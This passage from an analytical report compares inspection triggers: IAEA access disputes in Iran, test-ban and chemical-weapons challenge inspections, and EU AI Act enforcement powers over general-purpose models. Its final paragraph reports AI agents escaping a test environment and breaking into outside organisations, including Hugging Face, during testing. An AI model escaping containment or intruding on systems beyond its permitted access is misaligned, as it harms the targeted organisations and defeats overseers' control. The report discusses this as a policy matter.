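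The method works after long delays because uranium decays over hundreds of millions of years and because dust settles in cracks, drains and ventilation ducts. An invented example shows how thorough a clean-up must be. Suppose that work with uranium leaves a million particles in a building, that cleaners remove 99.9% of them, and that each remaining particle has a 0.5% chance of ending up on a cloth. The chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 survivors is

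1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

To cut it to about 5%, the cleaners would have to remove 99.999% of the particles, leaving only ten. In practice particles clump together, which makes the inspectors' task harder than this estimate implies.

In late 2003 and early 2004, Iran demolished and levelled Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran connected with its early weapons work. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, inspectors got access in June 2004, when sampling could no longer show anything, and Iran refused to let them see the rubble it had removed.

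Inspectors can also learn little from a particle about who brought it there, when, or how much material it came from, as the imported centrifuge parts showed. Centrifuges that have never run, computer models of a warhead and explosive tests without uranium leave no uranium particles. At Parchin, a military complex where the IAEA suspected explosive tests, inspectors asked for access in 2012 but did not get it until 2015. By then Iran had rebuilt much of the area, and the samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to support a conclusion.

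### Fordow, a plant with nothing to sample

On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and that their intelligence agencies had been watching it. Inspectors visited about a month later and found no centrifuges installed. Enrichment had not begun, so sampling could not detect any. The dispute was therefore about when Iran should have declared the plant.

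In 2003 Iran accepted modified Code 3.1, a stricter rule under which a state must describe a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. In 2007 Iran declared that it had gone back to the 180-day rule. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot make this change alone, because the safeguards agreement requires the agency's consent. If the IAEA is right, Iran violated its obligations when it decided to build a new plant and did not report the decision. On Iran's interpretation, it could build a complete enrichment plant in secret and declare it 180 days before use.

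Albright and colleagues trace Fordow to Iran's weapons programme of the early 2000s, which planned to use the plant to turn low-enriched uranium from Natanz into bomb material. Western intelligence detected it several years later. As in Syria, governments withheld an important warning during construction, but this time they made it public before anyone bombed the site, and the IAEA could place the plant under safeguards before it started operating. The IAEA Board demanded that Iran stop construction but did not make a new finding of non-compliance. The Security Council imposed further sanctions in June 2010, but Iran finished the plant.

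### The 24-day clock

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council (2015) endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. Iran would again apply its Additional Protocol, with its 24-hour notice. The deal added a procedure for cases in which Iran resisted access to an undeclared place:

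1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for clarification. There is no deadline for this step.
2. If the answer does not satisfy the IAEA, it requests access and gives its reasons in writing. The clock starts here.
3. Iran and the IAEA have 14 days to agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern.
4. If they fail, the Joint Commission, in which all eight parties sit, has seven days to decide what Iran must do. Five votes are enough.
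5. Iran has three days to carry out the decision.

This adds up to 24 days. The five-vote rule was designed to let the United States, the three European states and the EU overrule Iran, Russia and China together. When President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, only four of those five votes remained.

Critics had wanted inspections "anytime, anyplace", and they thought access could take even longer than 24 days. A letter in The Washington Times (2015) pointed out that Iran could spend months on the first step. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank in Washington, estimated 24 to 54 days. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* added the time for the deal's general dispute procedure, which could follow if Iran defied the Joint Commission.

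Defenders of the agreement replied that nobody could scrub away uranium in 24 days. NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, from an Iranian-American group that supported the agreement, also notes that 24 days is a maximum. If the Joint Commission decides on its first day, the total falls to 18 days. But the group treats work without nuclear material as a separate and harder problem.

Iran's record largely supports the claim about uranium. Inspectors found particles at Kalaye after several months of alterations and at a demolished plant after 16 years. The exceptions are Lavisan-Shian and perhaps Parchin, where Iran had far longer than 24 days to clean up. The critics are right about almost everything else inspectors look for, because a crew can remove containers, documents or idle centrifuges in one night, so even the protocol's 24 hours may be too long.

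### Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan

In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of documents on Iran's past weapons work. That September, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a nuclear store. From early November, satellite images showed workers scraping and landscaping the ground. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found several kinds of processed uranium, including low-enriched particles with uranium-236, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA concluded that containers there had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. But some containers had been removed intact in 2018 and taken to an unknown location, so inspectors confirmed the warning only after the material was gone.

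In January 2020 the IAEA requested complementary access to two more places, Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused because it considered the IAEA's questions to be based on fabricated Israeli intelligence. The IAEA's Board passed a resolution in June, and Iran agreed to give access in August. The notice period for such access is 24 hours, but Iran took seven months to agree. Albright and colleagues date the first request for Marivan to 2019 and believe it prompted Iran to hurriedly raze part of the site.

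Varamin was a pilot plant for processing uranium ore and converting it into the gas that centrifuges use. Iran ran it from 1999 to 2003 and demolished most of its buildings in 2004, but samples taken in August 2020 still contained uranium particles consistent with conversion. At Marivan, where the IAEA assesses that Iran tested high explosives for a bomb in 2003, samples also contained uranium. Inspectors couldn't enter the control bunker, and Iran later demolished it. In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium at Marivan, and the IAEA closed that question. The IAEA's assessment of the explosive tests rested on other information and did not change.

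Inspectors also measured less uranium than Iran had declared when it dissolved waste from uranium-metal experiments of 1995–2000. The IAEA determined that measurement error could not explain the gap. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency linked it to about 10 kg of undeclared metal, some of which Iran had used at Lavisan-Shian to make neutron sources for setting off a bomb. Inspectors could tell from the accounts that metal was missing, but not whether Iran had consumed it, hidden it or mixed it into declared stocks.

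Iran has long objected to the use of intelligence from its enemies. In the years after 2005, governments that supplied documents on its alleged weapons work often forbade the IAEA to give Iran copies, and Iran complained that it could not refute papers it was not allowed to examine. The objection was fair, and in the later investigation the IAEA gave Iran detailed information on the basis for its questions. In the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2025), Iran again objected to the use of third-party intelligence and blamed the particles on sabotage. Sabotage could explain particles at one site, but it is a poor explanation for particles at several sites, satellite images of departing containers and missing metal in Iran's own accounts.

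### From a finding to air strikes

The Board increased its pressure slowly. It expressed "profound concern" in June 2022 and called Iranian action "essential and urgent" that November. In June 2024 it censured Iran again by 20 votes to two, with 12 abstentions (USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024)). In November 2024 it asked for a comprehensive report, which the Director General delivered on 31 May 2025. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the main conclusion, that three of the sites belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA had no indication of a current systematic weapons programme.

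On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance and also found, under article 19, that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. It postponed the report to the Security Council because, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026), members wanted to give Iran more time to change course. The same day, Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began its attack that morning, and the visit never took place. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

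Britain, France and Germany then used snapback, the 2015 deal's mechanism for restoring sanctions. Once a party to the deal formally complains of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions return after 30 days unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. A permanent member can therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. The three governments complained on 28 August and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China dispute the validity of their return.

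Grossi and Iran's foreign minister meanwhile agreed in Cairo on procedures for renewed inspections, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November 2025, the same day the Board passed another resolution criticizing it. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all inspections for a time.

### What the IAEA knows in late 2026

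The IAEA last had a reliable figure for Iran's uranium on 13 June 2025. Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The 440.9 kg contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10 to 11 significant quantities. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the separative work (the standard measure of enrichment effort) needed to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons.

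Since the attacks of February 2026, inspectors have visited only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. In June, Grossi expected a memorandum between the United States and Iran to bring inspectors back (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). In July, he told Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that the IAEA believed the enriched uranium was still at the nuclear sites (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). But in November, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) quoted him as saying that the IAEA could not say where the uranium was or what had happened to it.

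The restricted IAEA report of 13 November, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, lists another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium as unlocated. By then inspectors had not seen the 60% uranium for 17 months, although the IAEA's timeliness goal for detecting diversion of such material is one month. Satellite images have shown vehicles near the tunnels where Iran stored 60% uranium. The IAEA also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, and Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, notes that inspectors cannot tell whether the plant contains any nuclear material.

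On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions (bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026)). According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), new UN measures were unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. Both voted in October against putting the matter on the Council's agenda, but vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, so Grossi was able to speak. Iran now refuses to readmit inspectors without a wider political settlement.

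| | Natanz and Kalaye | Fordow | Turquzabad | Varamin and Marivan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of activity | 1985, by Iran's later account | Early 2000s, according to Albright and colleagues | Storage from about 2009 | Varamin by 1999; Marivan tests in 2003 |
| First warning | August 2002, from exiles | September 2009, publicly; earlier to Western intelligence | September 2018, from Israel | 2018–2019, from the archive and IAEA analysis |
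| Request for access | September 2002 for Natanz; by May 2003 for Kalaye | September 2009 | By February 2019 | January 2020, possibly 2019 for Marivan |
| Access | February 2003; August 2003 for samples at Kalaye | October 2009 | February 2019 | August 2020 |
| Clean-up | Kalaye, before August 2003 | None known | From November 2018 | Varamin 2004; Marivan 2019–2021 |
| Non-compliance finding | 24 September 2005 | None separately | 12 June 2025 | 12 June 2025, for Iran's failure to cooperate |
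| Enforcement | UN sanctions from December 2006 | Further UN sanctions, June 2010 | Report to the Security Council, 9 September 2026 | As for Turquzabad |

The table omits the September 2025 sanctions, which were formally imposed for breaches of the 2015 deal, and the air strikes, which no UN body authorised.

### Did patience preserve access or waste time?

Those who favour slow escalation can point to how Iran responded to pressure. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol when the Board referred it to the Security Council in 2006, and in 2023 it barred several experienced inspectors. An Iranian official quoted by Iran International boasted that Iran had responded to an earlier resolution by increasing 60% enrichment sevenfold. Until June 2025 the IAEA still inspected Iranian facilities almost every day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* accepted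 that Iran had clearly broken its obligations but argued there was still time to negotiate.

Albright and colleagues wanted an immediate referral. They argue that earlier action by the Board led to a more intensive investigation and brought the IAEA more money and intelligence from its members. Patience produced few answers in the six years after 2019. Iran never explained the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin, and it accumulated its entire stock of uranium enriched to 60% during that time.

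A faster finding might not have prevented the stock. Iran enriched that uranium in declared plants, under inspection, and enrichment to 60% does not in itself violate a safeguards agreement. It did break the limits of the 2015 deal, but Iran abandoned those limits after the United States left the deal. The Board's case mostly concerned old activities at abandoned sites, while the greatest danger was the enriched uranium, which inspectors could measure. A finding in 2021 would have strengthened the legal case against Iran, but Russia and China would probably still have blocked new sanctions.

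If inspectors had reached Turquzabad in the first days after Netanyahu's speech, they might have found containers to open, and an earlier visit to Marivan might have included the buildings that Iran destroyed. On this evidence, the IAEA took too long to inspect after a warning. Its patience in reaching a finding after an inspection did less harm and probably preserved some access.

Israel and the United States acted on the opposite view, that a state so close to bomb material could not be left to inspectors. With 99% of the enrichment done, there was little time to stop Iran once it decided to build a bomb. Grossi himself thought the strikes of June 2025 had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to build one (CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*). But the strikes also ended the inspections that would have revealed a diversion. A government deciding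 whether to bomb should weigh that loss, which is large if the uranium survived, as Grossi believed a year later.

The strikes also made Iran's refusals harder to interpret. Iran accuses its attackers of exploiting the inspectors' legal authority, and its deputy foreign minister has suggested that requests to see damaged plants are meant to measure the damage from American bombs. An innocent state might also keep inspectors away from its damaged sites if it had twice come under attack soon after IAEA reports. But Iran also keeps inspectors out of nearly all the plants that nobody has bombed, where fear of helping an enemy assess the damage is a much weaker excuse.

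## The test-ban and chemical-weapons treaties: who may demand an inspection

In Iran the IAEA's staff decided when to ask for access, and Iran once took seven months to grant access that was due on 24 hours' notice. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments make the request, and deadlines are set in hours and days. The test-ban treaty, which dates from 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but has not yet entered into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. A test-ban inspection must be approved by vote, while a chemical-weapons inspection goes ahead unless enough votes are cast against it.

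### From a seismic signal to a request

Under the test-ban treaty, warnings of a possible nuclear test come mainly from the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network that records vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. According to the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), 307 of the planned 337 facilities are certified and operating.

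*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the network processes seismic data. Software compares the average strength of a station's signal over a short period with the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. The International Data Centre in Vienna then searches for a place and time that would explain the detections at several stations. Analysts review the resulting list of events and publish a bulletin.

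Seismic waves can help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but the explosion could be a mining blast. Radioactive xenon is better evidence of a nuclear test, because fission produces it and it can leak out of the ground. The gas may take days to drift to a station, and analysts then have to use wind data to trace it back to its source.

The organisation's staff send the data to every member state but cannot request an inspection themselves. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), only a state may do so, and it must rely on the network's data or on its own technical information, such as satellite images, rather than on a defector's story. Leaving requests to states helps to keep the network neutral, because host states own and operate the stations, and some might hesitate to supply data to an office that could use it to accuse them. But if the staff see a suspicious signal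 and no government wants a quarrel with the suspect, there will be no inspection. By contrast, the IAEA's Director General could himself demand a special inspection in North Korea.

### Deadlines for evidence that decays

Once a state has made a request, the test-ban procedure moves quickly.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The Director-General informs the accused state |
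| 72 hours after he asks for clarification | The accused state replies |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 days after the request | Inspectors arrive in the country |
| 25 days after approval | Inspectors submit a progress report |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

Speed matters because some of the best evidence disappears. An underground explosion causes small aftershocks, and their frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the explosion, so there are about a sixth as many on the sixth day as on the first. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, and argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the rock, has a half-life of 35 days. If a state requested an inspection on the day of a test and the team arrived six days later, about 45% of the xenon-133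 and 89% of the argon-37 would remain. If the state waited a month before making the request, less than 1% of the xenon and about half the argon would remain.

Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 km apart. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 km, so a seismic estimate of the location that is wrong by 20 km could send them to the wrong place. They must start with the least intrusive methods, such as visual searches, sampling and listening for aftershocks. They may drill for radioactive debris only if a majority of the Council approves.

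At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must approve an inspection. Substantive decisions ordinarily need a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, according to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019), so the threshold for an inspection is lower. But an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. After the progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop it.

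### Challenge inspections and managed access

Under the chemical convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The requesting state must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, which need not be technical. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It can negotiate the site's boundary, but it must grant access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. Inspectors may monitor traffic leaving the site in the meantime, and they have up to 84 hours for the inspection itself.

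As under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the accused state may use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to chemicals relevant to the convention. It may also ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in another way. The inspectors' final report assesses how much access and cooperation they received.

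Managed access reduces the harm to an innocent state, but it also makes inspectors less likely to detect a violation. If inspectors may enter 10 of 50 similar buildings, they have a 20% chance of choosing the one that contains a forbidden production line. An operator protecting a secret but legal process may also want to cover the same equipment as one hiding nerve gas production.

Both treaties try to discourage abusive requests. After a challenge inspection, the chemical convention's Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for one and, if so, considers making it pay some of the cost. The test-ban treaty's Council can charge a state that makes an abusive request for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and sit on the Council.

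### What the default does to a divided vote

The table gives invented votes on two requests, one concerning a real violation with ambiguous evidence and the other a false alarm. It assumes that the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council in question, which leaves 49 voters under the test-ban treaty and 39 under the chemical convention. Members divide in nearly the same proportions on both Councils.

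| | Test-ban treaty: 30 votes to start | Chemical convention: 31 votes to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 20 for inspecting, 14 against, 15 abstain: no inspection | 16 for inspecting, 11 against, 12 abstain: inspection |
| False alarm | 8 for inspecting, 26 against, 15 abstain: no inspection | 6 for inspecting, 21 against, 12 abstain: inspection |

Council members who want to offend nobody will tend to abstain. Under the test-ban treaty, abstentions block an inspection, which spares an innocent state but misses a violation. Under the chemical-weapons convention, they let it proceed, and nine members who decline to vote against a challenge inspection are enough to save it. The inspection will then catch a violator if the inspectors are good enough, but innocent states will be inspected too.

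Each treaty's default partly suits its subject. The monitoring network gives every government the same data on a suspected explosion, so an accuser with a good case has a chance of persuading 30 others. Chemical weapons have no such network, and the evidence will often be intelligence that the accuser cannot show to a large Council. A small production line can also disappear in days. Some proposals for monitoring compute would avoid a political vote by making certain triggers automatic.

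### Why no state has demanded a challenge inspection

No member of the chemical convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the convention sets a low barrier for requesting one. One reason is that a request is politically risky. It is a formal accusation about a particular place, and the information behind it may reveal what a spy or satellite saw. The accuser also bears the responsibility almost alone because the Council does not have to approve the request, whereas under the test-ban treaty at least 30 other governments would share that responsibility.

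Retaliation is also easy. A state that demands an inspection can expect a demand in return, and it too will need 31 votes to block the inspection. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of violating the convention at its base in Guantanamo Bay. An American request against another country could encourage that country's friends to ask for access to American military sites.

An accuser must also consider what happens if the inspectors find nothing. Suppose it is 60% confident that a violation has occurred, and inspectors would detect a real violation half the time. After a negative result, the formula from the Iraqi case gives a probability of 0.3/0.7, or 43%, that there was a violation. The suspicion would still be serious, but the accused would claim to have been cleared, and the accuser would find a second request harder to justify.

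Asking for clarification is simpler than demanding an inspection. A member that is asked about its compliance must answer within 10 days, and the two sides can keep the exchange private or agree to a visit. This probably resolves many minor doubts, but it often fails with a hostile government. In October 2021, 45 states used the 10-day rule to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

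For years, the United States has accused Russia and Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has not demanded an inspection. Being able to ask for clarification can't explain why a government stops there when it says publicly that it doesn't believe the answers. The United States had already faced much of the political fallout of an accusation, so fear of retaliation and of an inconclusive result better explain its restraint.

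*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that an American-led coalition should have demanded an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. Under the decision rule, doubt about a target was a reason to inspect it before bombing it. But the coalition also wanted to punish the attack and deter another, which an inspection alone could not have done. International inspectors had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre, in November 2017 and observed nothing prohibited. Another visit might also have found nothing, and a government determined to act had little reason to risk that.

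### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

In early February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its main test site. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details on 17 February, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that Yeaw considered almost certainly an explosion. The station belongs to the test-ban treaty's network, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. China called the accusation "completely groundless".

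On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) announced that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. Eleven days later it added that the network had recorded two very small events at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart, whose cause it could not determine from those data alone. The statements are compatible because the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The published coordinates are nearly 60 km apart, too far for a single inspection area to include both, though locations based on such weak signals may be very inaccurate.

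The reviewed bulletin lists only one event in the region that day, more than an hour later, and Kitov considers it too strong to be the alleged test. He estimates that the bulletin is incomplete below about magnitude 4. To find smaller events, he searched three days of data for signals resembling those of earlier events in the region, and found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry. Analysts had not reviewed these automatic results, and Kitov did not examine the 09:18 signals specifically because he did not know the time of the alleged explosion. Still, if such small events happen about ten times a day in the wider region, a weak signal is not remarkable in itself, and the case for a nuclear test depends on the signal's location and waveform.

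The signal, at magnitude 2.75, was much weaker than those from known tests. Ten Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Each unit of magnitude means a tenfold difference in ground motion, so even the smallest of these tests shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that an ordinary explosion of magnitude 2.75 would be equivalent to perhaps tens of tons of TNT.

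Yeaw says China "decoupled" the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, so that less of its energy entered the rock as seismic waves. Dando agrees that this could hide an explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. Kitov estimates that hiding about one kiloton would require a cavity some 20 metres in radius, but warns that radioactive material could escape through cracks in hard rock. Decoupling makes the accusation hard to refute, because a well-hidden test and a small earthquake would both produce a weak signal. Dando found the relative strength of different seismic waves consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

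Such doubt may justify an inspection but not enforcement. However, the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and all 44 states on a list must ratify it first. Nine have not, including the United States and China. The monitoring network already operates, but no government can demand that China admit inspectors.

| Step | Alleged test at Lop Nur |
|---|---|
| Start of activity | 22 June 2020, according to the United States |
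| First warning | Seismic signals the same day; public accusation in February 2026 |
| Request for access | None under the treaty, which is not in force |
| Access | None |
| Formal finding | None |
| Enforcement | None |

Even if the treaty had been in force, a request in February 2026 would have come more than five and a half years after the event. The aftershocks would have ended, and the xenon-133 and argon-37 would have decayed. Inspectors could still have looked for a cavity and longer-lived debris, but they would probably have needed to drill, which requires the Council's permission. The United States would also have had to win 30 votes with a signal that independent experts found inconclusive. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence.

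An inspection in 2020 would have had much better prospects, but only if someone had recognised the signal quickly. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* reports that on 30 September 2026 American scientists trying to improve such detection set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to test methods for detecting decoupled explosions.

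### Inspections without an accusation

In their missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each side a yearly quota of inspections, so neither had to accuse the other of cheating to get one. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year at first and 10 a year by the end. START, signed in 1991, allowed 15 a year to check declared data and 10 to count the warheads on missiles. Its successor New START allowed 18 a year until it expired on 5 February 2026, although inspections had stopped in 2020.

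Neither side had to give a reason, and inspectors named the site only after they arrived in the country. A visit therefore implied no suspicion and revealed no intelligence. Refusing one would also have looked worse than refusing a challenge inspection, because the host could not claim that it had been insulted by an accusation. The drawback is that most visits go to sites with no violation. If a country has 100 sites and inspectors choose 20 at random each year, a given site has a 20% chance of a visit in one year and a 49% chance of at least one visit over three years.

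Quotas work best for declared sites and for objects that a state can't easily remove, such as missiles in silos. They would do less to expose a nuclear test, even at a known site like Lop Nur. Inspectors who came once a year on a random date would arrive on average six months after an explosion, when less than 3% of the argon-37 would remain.

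## Compute reporting laws: what a report or alert allows an authority to do

No treaty in force lets one government demand an inspection of another's data centres. The existing triggers are in ordinary laws that bind companies rather than states. An authority enforcing such a law doesn't need a majority of governments to agree, and it can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, whereas the IAEA cannot fine a state. But most of these laws only require reporting. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, under which officials can test a model themselves after a warning.

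### From a notification to a fine in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations. This threshold is a total for the whole training, but *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives it as operations per second, a common mistake. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s reach the threshold in 29 days.

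*Article 52* of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, so a notification can be due before training ends. The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but must substantiate the claim. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

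| Step | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | Scientific panel |
| Request for information (91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Commission |
| Evaluation of a model (92) | The information received is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk | AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board |
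| Corrective measures (93) | "Necessary and appropriate"; for risk mitigation, "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Commission |
| Fine (101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Commission |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. A simple majority of the panel must support an alert (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*), which is 31 members if every seat is filled. *Article 90* also requires the panel to state its facts and reasons. The standard of suspicion is low, but proof that a company has falsified its paperwork would not justify an alert unless it also pointed to a risk or to an unclassified model.

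The Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but is not required to. It also does not have to wait for an alert, because *Article 91* lets it request information without any suspicion. It receives other warnings through a complaint tool and a secure channel for whistleblowers (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), and from companies that build products on someone else's model (European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026)). An alert therefore adds little legal power. Its main effect is probably political, because if the Commission ignored a majority of its own experts, it would have to explain why.

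*Article 92* allows an evaluation on grounds similar to those for an IAEA special inspection, in that the authority only has to lack sufficient information. A company that answers evasively therefore gives the AI Office legal grounds for an evaluation. The IAEA needs the state's agreement to inspect, but the Commission sets a deadline and can fine a company that misses it.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, with every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for a company to prepare for the test, but it increases C, the harm to an innocent party in the decision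 rule, because weights are easy to copy and a leak would be harder to trace.

The regulation gives the AI Office no power to enter a building, whereas EU competition officials can search a company's offices and seal rooms. The AI Office can examine a model it knows about, but it can't search a data centre for models the company has not declared. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha in Iraq likewise could not search the site for undeclared nuclear work.

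*Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures ranging from better documentation to the withdrawal of a model from the market. Oddly, the strict standard of "serious and substantiated concern" applies to risk mitigation but not to withdrawal, which would usually cost a company more. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of an infringement. These measures are aimed at a model's release, and none expressly stops a training run or the use of a model inside the company that made it.

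Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*). The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, withholding information, ignoring a requested measure or refusing access to a model (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before any fine. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends it.

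The inspection game from the nuclear cases gives a rough idea of how well the fine deters violations. A company with sales of €20 billion faces a fine of at most €600 million. If breaking a rule would earn it €2 billion, and it would lose that gain if caught, deterrence requires a detection probability of at least 2/(2 + 0.6), or about 77%, and detection must always lead to the maximum fine. If the company would keep the gain even when caught, the fine can't deter it at any detection probability. The power to withdraw a model is then the stronger deterrent, because it takes away some of what the company hoped to earn.

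### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. During that year it held technical discussions with developers, and it still regards such discussions as its "first tool of choice" (European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies (Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*), so they did not single out any company as a suspect.

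By then the Commission also had specific warnings. In July an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, another American developer, then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

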